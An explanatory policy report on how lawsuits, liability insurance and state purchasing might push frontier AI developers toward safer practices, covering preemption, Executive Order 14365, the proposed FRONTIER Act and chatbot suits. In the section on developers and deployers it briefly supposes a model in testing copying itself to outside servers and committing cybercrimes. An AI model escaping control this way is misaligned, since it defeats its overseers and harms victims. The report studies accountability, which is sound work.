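# Can insurance rules, lawsuits and state purchasing make AI developers safer without federal action?

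## How could a lawsuit, an insurance policy or a state contract change what an AI developer does?

U.S. states regulate insurance, make most accident law and buy technology for their own agencies. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence, so some of the pressure on AI companies to build safer systems may have to come through these state powers. The companies discussed here are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

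Lawsuits, insurance and state purchasing can influence AI developers through money. A court can order a developer to pay for harm, an insurer can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it, and a state agency can buy from another company. States can also legislate on AI directly, as California and New York have done. Insurance law has a further appeal for states because, under reverse preemption, a state insurance law can survive a conflicting federal statute.

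### Paying for harm

Tort liability is the duty, enforced by private lawsuits, to pay for harm wrongfully caused to others. It compensates victims, and economists also treat it as a way of preventing accidents. A company that expects to pay for the harm it does has a reason to take precautions, but only those that cost less than the harm they are likely to prevent.

Steven Shavell, a Harvard professor of law and economics, worked out much of the theory. In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), he writes the cost of an activity's accidents as x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. The best level of care for society is the one that minimizes this sum. If the injurer has to pay h every time, it bears the whole sum itself, so self-interest leads it to choose that level.

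Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. Closer monitoring would cost $20 million a year and halve the chance of an accident, which cuts the expected loss by $50 million. A developer that is liable for the full $10 billion and able to pay it would therefore come out $30 million a year ahead on average by monitoring, even if no official required it.

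The calculation depends on victims suing and winning. Some cannot trace the harm to its source, and others find a lawsuit too expensive. If the developer expects to pay less than 40 cents on each dollar of harm, the saving drops below $20 million and the monitoring costs more than it saves.

Courts have two main rules for deciding who pays for harm. Under strict liability, someone who causes harm pays for it even if they took reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. Under negligence, someone who causes harm pays only if they took less care than the court thinks reasonable. American courts ordinarily apply negligence and keep strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities.

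In Shavell's simplest model, negligence and strict liability produce the same level of care. Under negligence, a developer buys the monitoring because doing so frees it from liability, provided the court counts monitoring as part of reasonable care. The two rules have different effects on conduct that a court cannot see or does not judge. To apply negligence, a court has to know which precautions were available, what they cost and what the defendant did. If no court would notice a useful precaution, taking it does not protect the developer under negligence, but it still lowers the damages the developer can expect to pay under strict liability. The same problem affects how much of an activity a firm undertakes. A careful driver on a needlessly long trip is not negligent, even though the extra miles put pedestrians at risk.

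Weil has used this last point to argue for strict liability at the AI frontier, where a model may do harm that no known precaution would have prevented. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale disagrees, arguing in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a jury can find that releasing such a model was itself careless. He also argues that strict liability would discourage releases that mostly benefit people other than the developer.

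### When the harm is larger than the firm

A developer that cannot pay the full damages it might owe is judgment-proof, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) describes an injurer with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000 and behaves exactly as if the liability were $30,000. Limited assets affect which business a firm chooses as well as how much care it takes. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which may build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses because it cannot lose more than the $100 million.

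If the AI developer has only $2 billion to lose, its expected loss is $20 million a year without the monitoring and $10 million with it. Monitoring would cost the developer $20 million and save it $10 million, so it does not monitor, even though monitoring would still prevent $50 million of expected harm to other people. The monitoring pays for itself only if the developer has at least $4 billion to lose, since half a percent of $4 billion is $20 million.

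That arithmetic assumes strict liability. Negligence narrows the gap, because a developer that takes reasonable care is not liable even if an accident happens. For the $2 billion developer, the $20 million cost of monitoring then equals the expected loss it avoids. Ramakrishnan makes the same point with a developer that has less than $1 trillion and can release a model in two ways, one with a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release, since either accident would ruin it. Under negligence, the safer release improves its chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care. He concedes that the size of this incentive depends on how closely a court's idea of reasonable care follows the real reduction in risk.

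A small effect works in the other direction. In a ruinous accident, a firm would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway, so safety effectively costs slightly less for a firm near insolvency. Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, reviews this literature in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) and notes that the effect shrinks as accidents become rarer. In the example, it is worth 0.5% of $20 million, or $100,000 a year, too little to change the decision.

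The largest developers have far more than $2 billion to lose, but some of the accidents that worry people would cause far more than $10 billion in damage. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and argues that no single AI firm could pay for a catastrophe on that scale.

### What insurance does to the calculation

A developer with liability insurance pays a yearly premium, and the insurer pays the victims. The developer usually pays the first part of each loss itself, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a maximum called the policy limit. Insurers in turn buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, so that one very large claim does not bankrupt them. Liability insurers pay most of the money that American tort victims receive, about 93.5% in 1990 according to Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation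 of Liability Insurance*.

Insurance can create moral hazard, the drop in care that can follow when someone else pays for the loss. If a policy covers the full $10 billion at a premium that never changes, monitoring saves the developer nothing, so it skips the monitoring and keeps its $20 million. A deductible restores some of the incentive, but with a flat premium it would have to reach $4 billion in this example before monitoring saved the developer money.

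Shavell uses an example to show why a policyholder might accept a share of the risk. A $1,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. If an insurer that cannot see the precaution offers full cover, the policyholder has no reason to take the precaution, so the policy costs $10,000. With only $60,000 of cover, the policyholder has $40,000 at stake, and the precaution saves an expected $1,200, more than it costs. The insurer can foresee this, so it charges $4,200. Many buyers would prefer the partial policy.

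Insurance strengthens the incentive to monitor if the insurer can see whether the developer is doing it. If the insurer also charges a fair premium, one equal to the claims it expects to pay, cover for the whole $10 billion costs $100 million a year without the monitoring and $50 million with it. Even a developer that owns only $2 billion then saves $50 million by spending $20 million. Partial cover can be enough. Each $1 billion that an accident would cost the insurer or the developer adds $5 million to the yearly saving, so the monitoring breaks even when their combined loss would be $4 billion. The developer with $2 billion of its own at risk therefore needs another $2 billion of cover to break even.

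The developer has little reason to buy that cover. After a $10 billion accident, the victims would take both the $2 billion policy and the developer's own $2 billion, so the policy would help them but not the firm. Full cover would protect the firm's $2 billion, but four fifths of the $100 million premium would pay for losses the firm could never have borne. Shavell proved in 1986 that a judgment-proof firm buys no liability insurance if it is indifferent to risk, and that a more cautious one buys none if its assets fall below a certain level. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, expects that frontier developers will likewise not insure against catastrophes. That expected gap in cover is the main economic argument for an insurance mandate, a law that requires a business to carry cover before it operates.

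Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. If insurers could not observe care, the $2 billion developer's financial incentive to monitor would fall from $10 million to zero. Compulsory insurance might still discourage some dangerous projects, because the developer would pay for their expected harm through the premium, but it would not make the remaining projects safer.

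An insurer may be able to check only some of the care an AI developer takes. Shavell's 1986 article contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can verify easily, with the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which it may be unable to judge. Weil thinks an insurer could base its prices on the computing power used in training, the results of capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer deploys the model. Like safety devices, these are relatively easy to check. As with the operators' training, an insurer may be unable to judge whether a company's managers act on a worrying test result, which may matter more.

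### The insurer's tools

Price is one of several ways an insurer can affect conduct. In an article for the Cato Institute, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue describe insurers as private safety regulators and explain the methods insurers use. Their example of pricing is the discount, often 20%, that car insurers give owners who install an antitheft transmitter. Owners decide whether the device is worth it, so those who would gain little from it can decline.

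Insurers also inspect their customers' operations. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill operator builds the site and disposes of waste, and the engineers give instructions where they find problems. Verifying every application in advance would cost too much, so insurers tend to accept the answers on the form, look closely at the few customers who make a claim, and cancel the policy if an important answer turns out to be false.

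An insurer can go beyond advice by making cover conditional on certain practices and refusing claims from policyholders that did not follow them. Weil proposes that AI insurers keep monitoring a developer after the policy begins and continue cover only if it fixes safety problems as they appear. A new frontier training run, or a decision to let the public download a model, would trigger a new assessment.

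An insurer's last resort is to refuse to sell a policy. This puts pressure on people who cannot do without cover, and Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, mentions home buyers who need a mortgage, drivers, and professionals such as doctors and engineers. A developer that can lawfully train and sell models without insurance can ignore a refusal.

Trout adds two collective tools, paying for safety research and lobbying for stricter rules. He also reports sceptics' evidence that insurers have sometimes underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes, and he tries to set out when the safety gains from insurance outweigh the moral hazard it creates. None of these tools does much unless developers can be held liable for harm. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that a company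 that does not expect to pay for harm has no reason to insure against it. Even if a state required that company to buy insurance, the premium would not reflect the risk.

### What a buyer can ask for

A developer owes the promises in a purchase contract to the buyer, and makes them to win the sale. The tort duty to take reasonable care, by contrast, does not come from a contract, and a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, according to an essay in Lawfare. The buyer chooses the contract's terms in advance and can enforce them before anyone is hurt, by withholding payment or ending the contract. An insurer can also set terms in advance, but it does so to limit the claims it will have to pay. A state agency usually has no such money at risk, so it may have less reason to check that the developer kept its promises.

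If a state makes the $20 million monitoring a condition of purchase, the developer compares that cost with the profit on the sale, whatever the size of the possible accident. It will add the monitoring for a contract that earns $30 million a year, but not for one that earns $5 million. This is true even of a developer with only $2 billion, because a firm that could not pay full damages after an accident still loses as much profit as a richer firm would when it loses the customer. The benefit also depends on what the contract covers. Monitoring only the state's own use of a model does nothing for people harmed through other uses.

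### Developers and deployers

Many of the businesses and agencies that use AI are deployers, meaning they use another company's model in their own products or work. A hospital, for example, might use one to answer patients' questions. Pressure on a deployer may not reach the developer that built the model. If the hospital's insurer requires a nurse to check every answer, patients may be safer even though the model has not changed. A state that buys software from a small vendor may have no contract with the company whose model the software uses. Developers might still make their models safer if enough cautious deployers took their business elsewhere.

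Developers and deployers can also divide the cost of accidents between themselves by contract. Weil and Arnold would give them wide freedom to do so, except when the victim is an outsider who had no chance to bargain. Trout similarly distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from those that hurt bystanders. Customers care about their own safety and can shop around, which gives developers some of the same incentive to be safe that liability would, but bystanders have no such influence.

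Two of Trout's examples show how much it can matter whether these tools target the deployer or the developer. In one, a firm uses another company's AI coding agent, which introduces a bug and shuts down a widely used technology platform. Victims could sue the deployer, an insurer could price the deployer's policy, and a contract could cover the agent's use. In the other, a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several serious cybercrimes before anyone stops it. That case involves no deployer or customer, so liability or insurance can prevent such an accident only by applying directly to the developer.

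## How much can states do if Washington objects?

The federal government can most easily override state laws that apply directly to AI developers. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it preempts, and courts can also infer preemption, for instance when a company could not obey both laws. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains in *Dec. 2025 Executive Order on AI and Implications for State Insurance Regulation* (2026) that a federal agency can override state law only if Congress has authorized it to.

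Congress has not passed a general law overriding state AI laws. A president who opposes them has to persuade Congress to act, challenge the laws in court, or put political and financial pressure on the states. The Trump administration has tried all three. State insurance laws are the hardest for it to override, because of the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945.

### The McCarran-Ferguson Act

For decades, courts treated insurance as a local business outside Congress's power over interstate commerce. The Supreme Court abandoned that view in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944). The decision exposed insurers to federal antitrust law and put the states' own insurance rules and taxes in doubt. Congress responded the next year with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which left insurance regulation to the states. The act's reverse preemption clause bars courts from reading an Act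 of Congress to "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law enacted "for the purpose of regulating the business of insurance", unless the federal statute "specifically relates to the business of insurance".

A court applying the clause will side with the state if the federal statute does not specifically relate to insurance, the state passed its law to regulate the business of insurance, and the federal statute would invalidate, impair or supersede that law.

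Congress can take the protection away by legislating about insurance. Florida barred most banks from selling insurance, while a federal statute allowed national banks in small towns to sell it. In *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the federal statute specifically related to insurance and therefore overrode Florida's ban.

In *Group Life & Health Insurance Co. v. Royal Drug Co.* (1979), the Supreme Court considered what counts as the "business of insurance." Blue Shield of Texas had agreements with certain pharmacies, which charged its policyholders $2 per prescription and recovered the cost of the drugs from the insurer. Other pharmacies sued under antitrust law, and Blue Shield claimed McCarran-Ferguson's separate antitrust exemption. The Court held 5–4 that the agreements were not the business of insurance. They let the insurer buy drugs cheaply, but they did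 not spread policyholders' risk and were not contracts between the insurer and its policyholders. A law or practice therefore does not qualify just because an insurer is involved.

The justices read the phrase more broadly when the question was preemption. *U.S. Department of the Treasury v. Fabe* (1993) concerned an Ohio law that paid a failed insurer's policyholders before the federal government, although a federal statute put the government first. The Court, again split five to four, asked whether Ohio's aim was to adjust, manage or control the business of insurance. It upheld the priority for policyholders, because paying claims is central to what an insurer sells, and the priority for liquidation costs. It did not uphold the priority for the insurer's employees and general creditors. A court can therefore protect part of a state statute from preemption without protecting the rest.

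*Humana v. Forsyth* (1999) dealt with the meaning of "impair". Policyholders in Nevada accused Humana of negotiating secret hospital discounts and keeping the savings, so that patients paid more than their agreed share of the bill. They sued under a federal racketeering statute that allows triple damages. Humana argued that such suits would impair Nevada's system of insurance remedies. The Court unanimously disagreed, holding that federal law can operate beside state insurance law unless it directly conflicts with state regulation, frustrates a declared state policy or interferes with the state's administration of its rules.

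### Three AI laws under the test

Suppose a state bars liability insurers from excluding harm caused by AI from their policies. This rule governs the contract between insurer and policyholder, so it would meet even the narrow definition in *Royal Drug*. If Congress later banned all state rules on AI without mentioning insurance, a court would probably read the ban as leaving this rule in place.

A rule that insurers report their AI claims to the state insurance regulator is also fairly secure. Regulators use loss data to judge whether premiums are adequate and insurers can pay, which is ordinary insurance supervision. The state's case would be weaker if it also made insurers collect safety reports from AI developers and pass them to an agency that polices AI. A court might then decide that the state was really regulating developers. Under the approach in *Fabe*, the court could protect the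 claims reporting but not the rest.

An insurance mandate on frontier developers is the least secure option. It would apply to companies that are not insurers, and the state's main purpose would be to make AI safer or ensure that victims are compensated. It would not change what insurers owe their customers or how they run their business. A state could argue that compulsory cover spreads risk and that deciding who must carry insurance is a way of managing the insurance business. But that argument is hard to limit. If a duty on a developer counts as insurance regulation because it involves a policy, a state could protect almost any safety rule by making it a condition of cover.

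A state could limit the damage by putting the developer's duty to buy insurance in one part of the law and the rules for insurers, such as minimum terms and claims handling, in another. A court could then protect the rules for insurers under McCarran-Ferguson even if it did not protect the duty to buy. Losing that protection would not by itself invalidate the duty to buy, because a challenger would still need a federal law that conflicts with it.

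### The executive order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set a policy of "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with this policy. The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days and make states that have them ineligible for certain federal broadband grants. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider how they might use their existing powers to override state rules.

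Under the order, White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. The draft was not to preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most data center infrastructure, or how state governments buy and use AI. The exceptions did not include insurance or tort law. These exceptions apply only to the proposed legislation, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a state law in an excepted area.

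Sullivan & Cromwell says the order "does not (and cannot) preempt state law" because it is an instruction to federal officials. The privacy group EPIC also contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). By mid-July 2026, four months after the deadline, the Commerce Department had not published its list.

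Lawyers disagree about whether McCarran-Ferguson applies to executive orders. Read literally, the clause does not cover them, because it restricts how courts interpret an "Act of Congress". *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) gives this reading some support. California had required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs find unpaid claims. The Supreme Court held that this requirement interfered with agreements the president had made with Germany, Austria and France. It also held that McCarran-Ferguson did not protect the requirement, because Congress had aimed the act at domestic commerce legislation, not the president's conduct of foreign affairs. The administration might try to extend the case to AI by stressing global competition, but it would have no comparable foreign agreement to rely on.

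The other reading focuses on the powers officials would use to carry out the order, rather than on the order itself. A federal agency trying to override a state insurance rule would have to rely on a statute, and McCarran-Ferguson governs how courts read that statute. Sullivan & Cromwell therefore sees minimal risk to state insurance regulation from the instructions to the two commissions. The choice between the readings matters more when the administration does not need a statute to displace state law. For example, McCarran-Ferguson does not stop it from withholding a grant if Congress has given it that discretion.

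The McCarran-Ferguson Act does not protect a state from most constitutional claims. In *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Ward* (1985), the Supreme Court held that an Alabama tax favoring in-state insurers could violate the Equal Protection Clause despite the Act. The Justice Department has relied on the same clause to challenge a Colorado law that required AI developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring, housing and insurance. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the federal government joined the case in April 2026, arguing that companies could comply only by taking race, sex and religion into account. Colorado has since dropped the law in that form. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes it as repealed, while the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes it as revised.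 The firm warns that state rules against discriminatory use of AI by insurers could face similar challenges.

The Justice Department has also backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. As of August 20, 2026, a federal judge was considering whether to block the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

The task force could also argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce. Courts infer a limit on such laws, called the dormant Commerce Clause, from Congress's power over commerce. The Supreme Court made these challenges harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined pigs, although farms in other states raised nearly all the pork sold there. The Court held that a state law is not invalid just because it has large effects elsewhere.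 A law is still vulnerable if it discriminates against out-of-state companies or if its burden on commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. State insurance laws avoid this problem because the Court held in 1981 that McCarran-Ferguson removed all Commerce Clause limits on state regulation of the insurance business. A mandate on developers would be exempt from those limits only if a court treated it as insurance regulation.

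Federal pressure can also work before a bill becomes law. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader, calling the bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote.

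### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could settle much of this with a statute. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the leading proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

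The draft would have displaced a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on labeling AI-generated media, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought the wording could also reach three state laws on frontier developers. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court against state measures.

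In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual outside audit. The very largest would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess a developer's safety. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

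Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification of how developers manage that risk, and reports to government about safety incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law section 9 targets. Fiefia's bill would lose its safety plans and incident reports but could keep a separate child protection plan, because states could still pass laws to protect minors from AI.

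The bill also preserves state laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers, rules for deployers and users, and rules on how state governments buy and use AI. A state could therefore still require safety testing in its own contracts, where it already has more freedom than it does as a regulator.

Ordinary negligence and product liability law should survive as generally applicable law, though Section 230, the statute that protects websites from liability for their users' posts, may separately limit some suits. A developer might still argue that federal law blocks some negligence claims, such as a claim that it was careless not to commission an outside audit. It could cite *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on extra state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked a patient's negligence claims, because a damages award can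 work like a regulation. The plaintiff could reply, with good reason, that the exception for general laws covers the claim.

A state statute that made only frontier developers strictly liable would not qualify for that exception, because it targets AI developers. But it would need the exception only if section 9 blocked it, and a duty to pay for harm is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. Neither is a duty merely to carry insurance. A requirement that an insurer also inspect the developer's safety practices would be more vulnerable, because the bill blocks state-required assessments by outsiders of how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The bill also blocks any requirement that a developer obtain "certification" or "other approval" before release, if the requirement relates to reducing that risk. A developer could argue that mandatory proof of insurance is a form of approval.

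The state could hardly rely on McCarran-Ferguson here. Section 9 does not mention insurance, so the state could in principle still claim reverse preemption. But the Act best protects state rules for insurers, and section 9 restricts rules for developers. An insurer's own demand for an audit would raise less difficulty because it would come from a private contract, not state law. An insurance mandate that left safety conditions to insurers would therefore be safer in court, but the state would lose control over what insurers check.

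The bill also does not define "new", so a state could argue that obligations already in force when the bill passed are exempt, although the sponsors clearly mean to cover existing statutes. The bill counts any company that builds an AI model as a developer, and its ban on state incident reporting covers safety incidents involving "an AI model" of any size. A state might therefore be unable to require reports from smaller developers that the federal reporting duties do not cover.

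In exchange, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and help enforce penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had objected to the June draft's preemption, now backs the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation considers the bill an improvement but wants further changes, and complains that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

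### The next Congress

Broadband Breakfast reports that on November 19, 2026, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would let more protective state laws stand. The July version would block such laws in the three areas it covers. Under the revision, California could keep any parts of SB 53 that are stricter than the federal rules, and a state could require audits as part of an insurance mandate. Courts would still have to decide whether a state law is more protective if, for example, it requires faster but less detailed incident reports.

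LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to start again.

Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms, which improves the prospects of a federal floor, since Trahan will be in the majority. But Trump has demanded a single national standard and could veto a law that lets stricter state rules survive, and an override would need two thirds of both chambers. Andy Jung of TechFreedom argued before the elections, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), that displacing state AI laws would require a bipartisan deal. Until the parties reach one, states can keep passing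 AI laws, but they risk a federal lawsuit or the loss of a grant.

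## When can an AI developer be made to pay under state law?

People who blame an AI model for an injury can sue its developer under ordinary state tort law, without an AI statute. Most who have sued so far blame chatbots. OpenAI alone faced a dozen suits by August 2026, over alleged wrongful deaths, mental distress and a "dangerous public nuisance", according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

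### Negligence and product liability

In a negligence suit, the plaintiff must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused a kind of injury the law compensates. Breach is hard to prove for the most advanced AI systems because companies and courts have not settled what careful development involves. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Most plaintiffs therefore have to show that the company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

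A developer cannot win just by showing that its rivals take the same precautions. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable after barges sank in a storm, because its tugs lacked working radios that would have warned the crews, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. A jury could likewise find that every AI developer tests too little, but it needs evidence of what a careful company would have done. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because Walters had not shown that the company failed to take reasonable care.

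Sometimes the accident itself is evidence of carelessness. If a self-driving car runs a red light, for example, a court may infer fault without examining the software, according to Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University. Ramakrishnan wants courts to apply a similar rule to frontier models. If a model did something much like a crime, or clearly fell short of the safety people are entitled to expect, the case would go to a jury even if the plaintiff had no other proof of carelessness.

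In a product liability suit, the plaintiff must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. AI suits mostly allege a design defect, meaning a flaw in the product's plan, or a failure to warn of a danger. Lawyers often call this strict liability, but many courts weigh a design's risks against its usefulness and the cost of a safer alternative, which is close to asking whether the designer was careful. In practice, plaintiffs benefit because they can focus on the product and don't have to prove what managers knew. For example, they might propose a safer design in which a chatbot stops and offers help when a teenager describes a suicide plan.

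It is easier to make a developer pay in California than in most states. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Who has the burden of proof matters a good deal in AI cases because developers hold most of the relevant evidence, including test results and conversation logs.

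### Products, speech and Section 230

Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have often treated software as a service and put information in a separate category. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might also be a product.

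A federal judge in Florida applied a similar distinction to AI in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer, aged 14, had died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. She also let Garcia pursue claims that Google had supplied a component of the product and had knowingly helped Character Technologies.

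The companies had argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. Judge Conway declined to accept this so early in the case, though she allowed the companies to assert their users' right to receive speech. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and a higher court could disagree. That would weaken claims about what a chatbot said more than claims about age checks or parental alerts.

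Section 230 protects a website from liability only for information that someone else provided. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so its developer has a weaker claim to this protection than a social network has for its users' posts. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss the case. The defense may be stronger if a model mostly repeats text from a website.

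Courts have also allowed some claims about a platform's design, as in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), where parents sued over a fatal car crash that they blamed on a Snapchat feature displaying the user's speed. Two juries accepted related arguments against social media companies in March 2026. In Los Angeles, jurors found that Meta and YouTube had designed their apps negligently and awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. In New Mexico, jurors ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law in a child safety case. An AI developer could argue that its case is different because neither verdict depended on machine-written text, but both show that juries are willing to blame a product's design for psychological harm.

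### Causation and misuse

The plaintiff must also show that the harm would probably not have happened without the carelessness or defect. In suicide cases, defendants point to the victim's history and to the victim's own decision. *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) may also help them in California. The state's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counseled a young man, but were not therapists, had no duty to prevent his suicide. A plaintiff could answer that a chatbot's developer did more than fail to help, because it designed a system that encouraged the suicide.

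Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they claim under both strict liability and negligence that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively and did not adequately warn of its dangers. They are also suing for wrongful death and unfair competition, according to MLex's *Matthew and Maria Raine*. OpenAI answered that Adam had broken its terms of use and evaded its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents contend that he and ChatGPT also discussed methods of suicide in the same conversations. A jury would have to decide whether a safer design would have saved him.

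Causation is harder to prove when a third person does the harm. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to plan an attack. The victims would have to prove that the model gave meaningful help beyond what a search engine offers. They would also have to overcome the argument that the terrorist's crime, rather than the developer's carelessness, is the legal cause. Courts often reject this argument if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A developer that had tested whether its model could help with weapons would struggle to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable. Juries can also divide responsibility, as one did between Tesla and a distracted driver in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025).

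A developer may even be sued for failing to stop a user. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, alleging that a warning to the police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT could have prevented it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The closest precedent in California is *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), which required therapists to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatened. Therapists have a special relationship with their patients, and a court would have to decide whether a company that monitors millions of conversations has a comparable relationship with its users.

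### Waivers and financial losses

Terms of service can require users to settle disputes in private arbitration or accept a low limit on damages. A mother told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to hold her to arbitration and a $100 limit because her son had agreed to its terms at 15. Courts can refuse to enforce some of these clauses, and minors can often cancel contracts. The clauses do not bind bystanders who never accepted them.

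Bystanders face a different obstacle because negligence law generally does not compensate pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from an injury to the plaintiff's own body or property. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses could not recover their lost income from the gas company in negligence. If an AI agent shut down a payment network, shops that lost sales probably could not recover either. Courts adopted the rule because one accident can cause financial losses to an almost unlimited number of people, but the rule also means that a careless developer may pay for only a small part of the damage.

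Ramakrishnan would relax the rule for AI. He thinks courts should recognize a duty to avoid economic or emotional injury when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, such as fraud. A person who commits fraud already has to pay for financial losses, so the change would prevent a developer from escaping liability just because the deception came from a machine.

### What the chatbot suits have changed

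Garcia and the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case reached a jury. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other suits, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The main product of the litigation was Judge Conway's ruling, which no appeals court reviewed.

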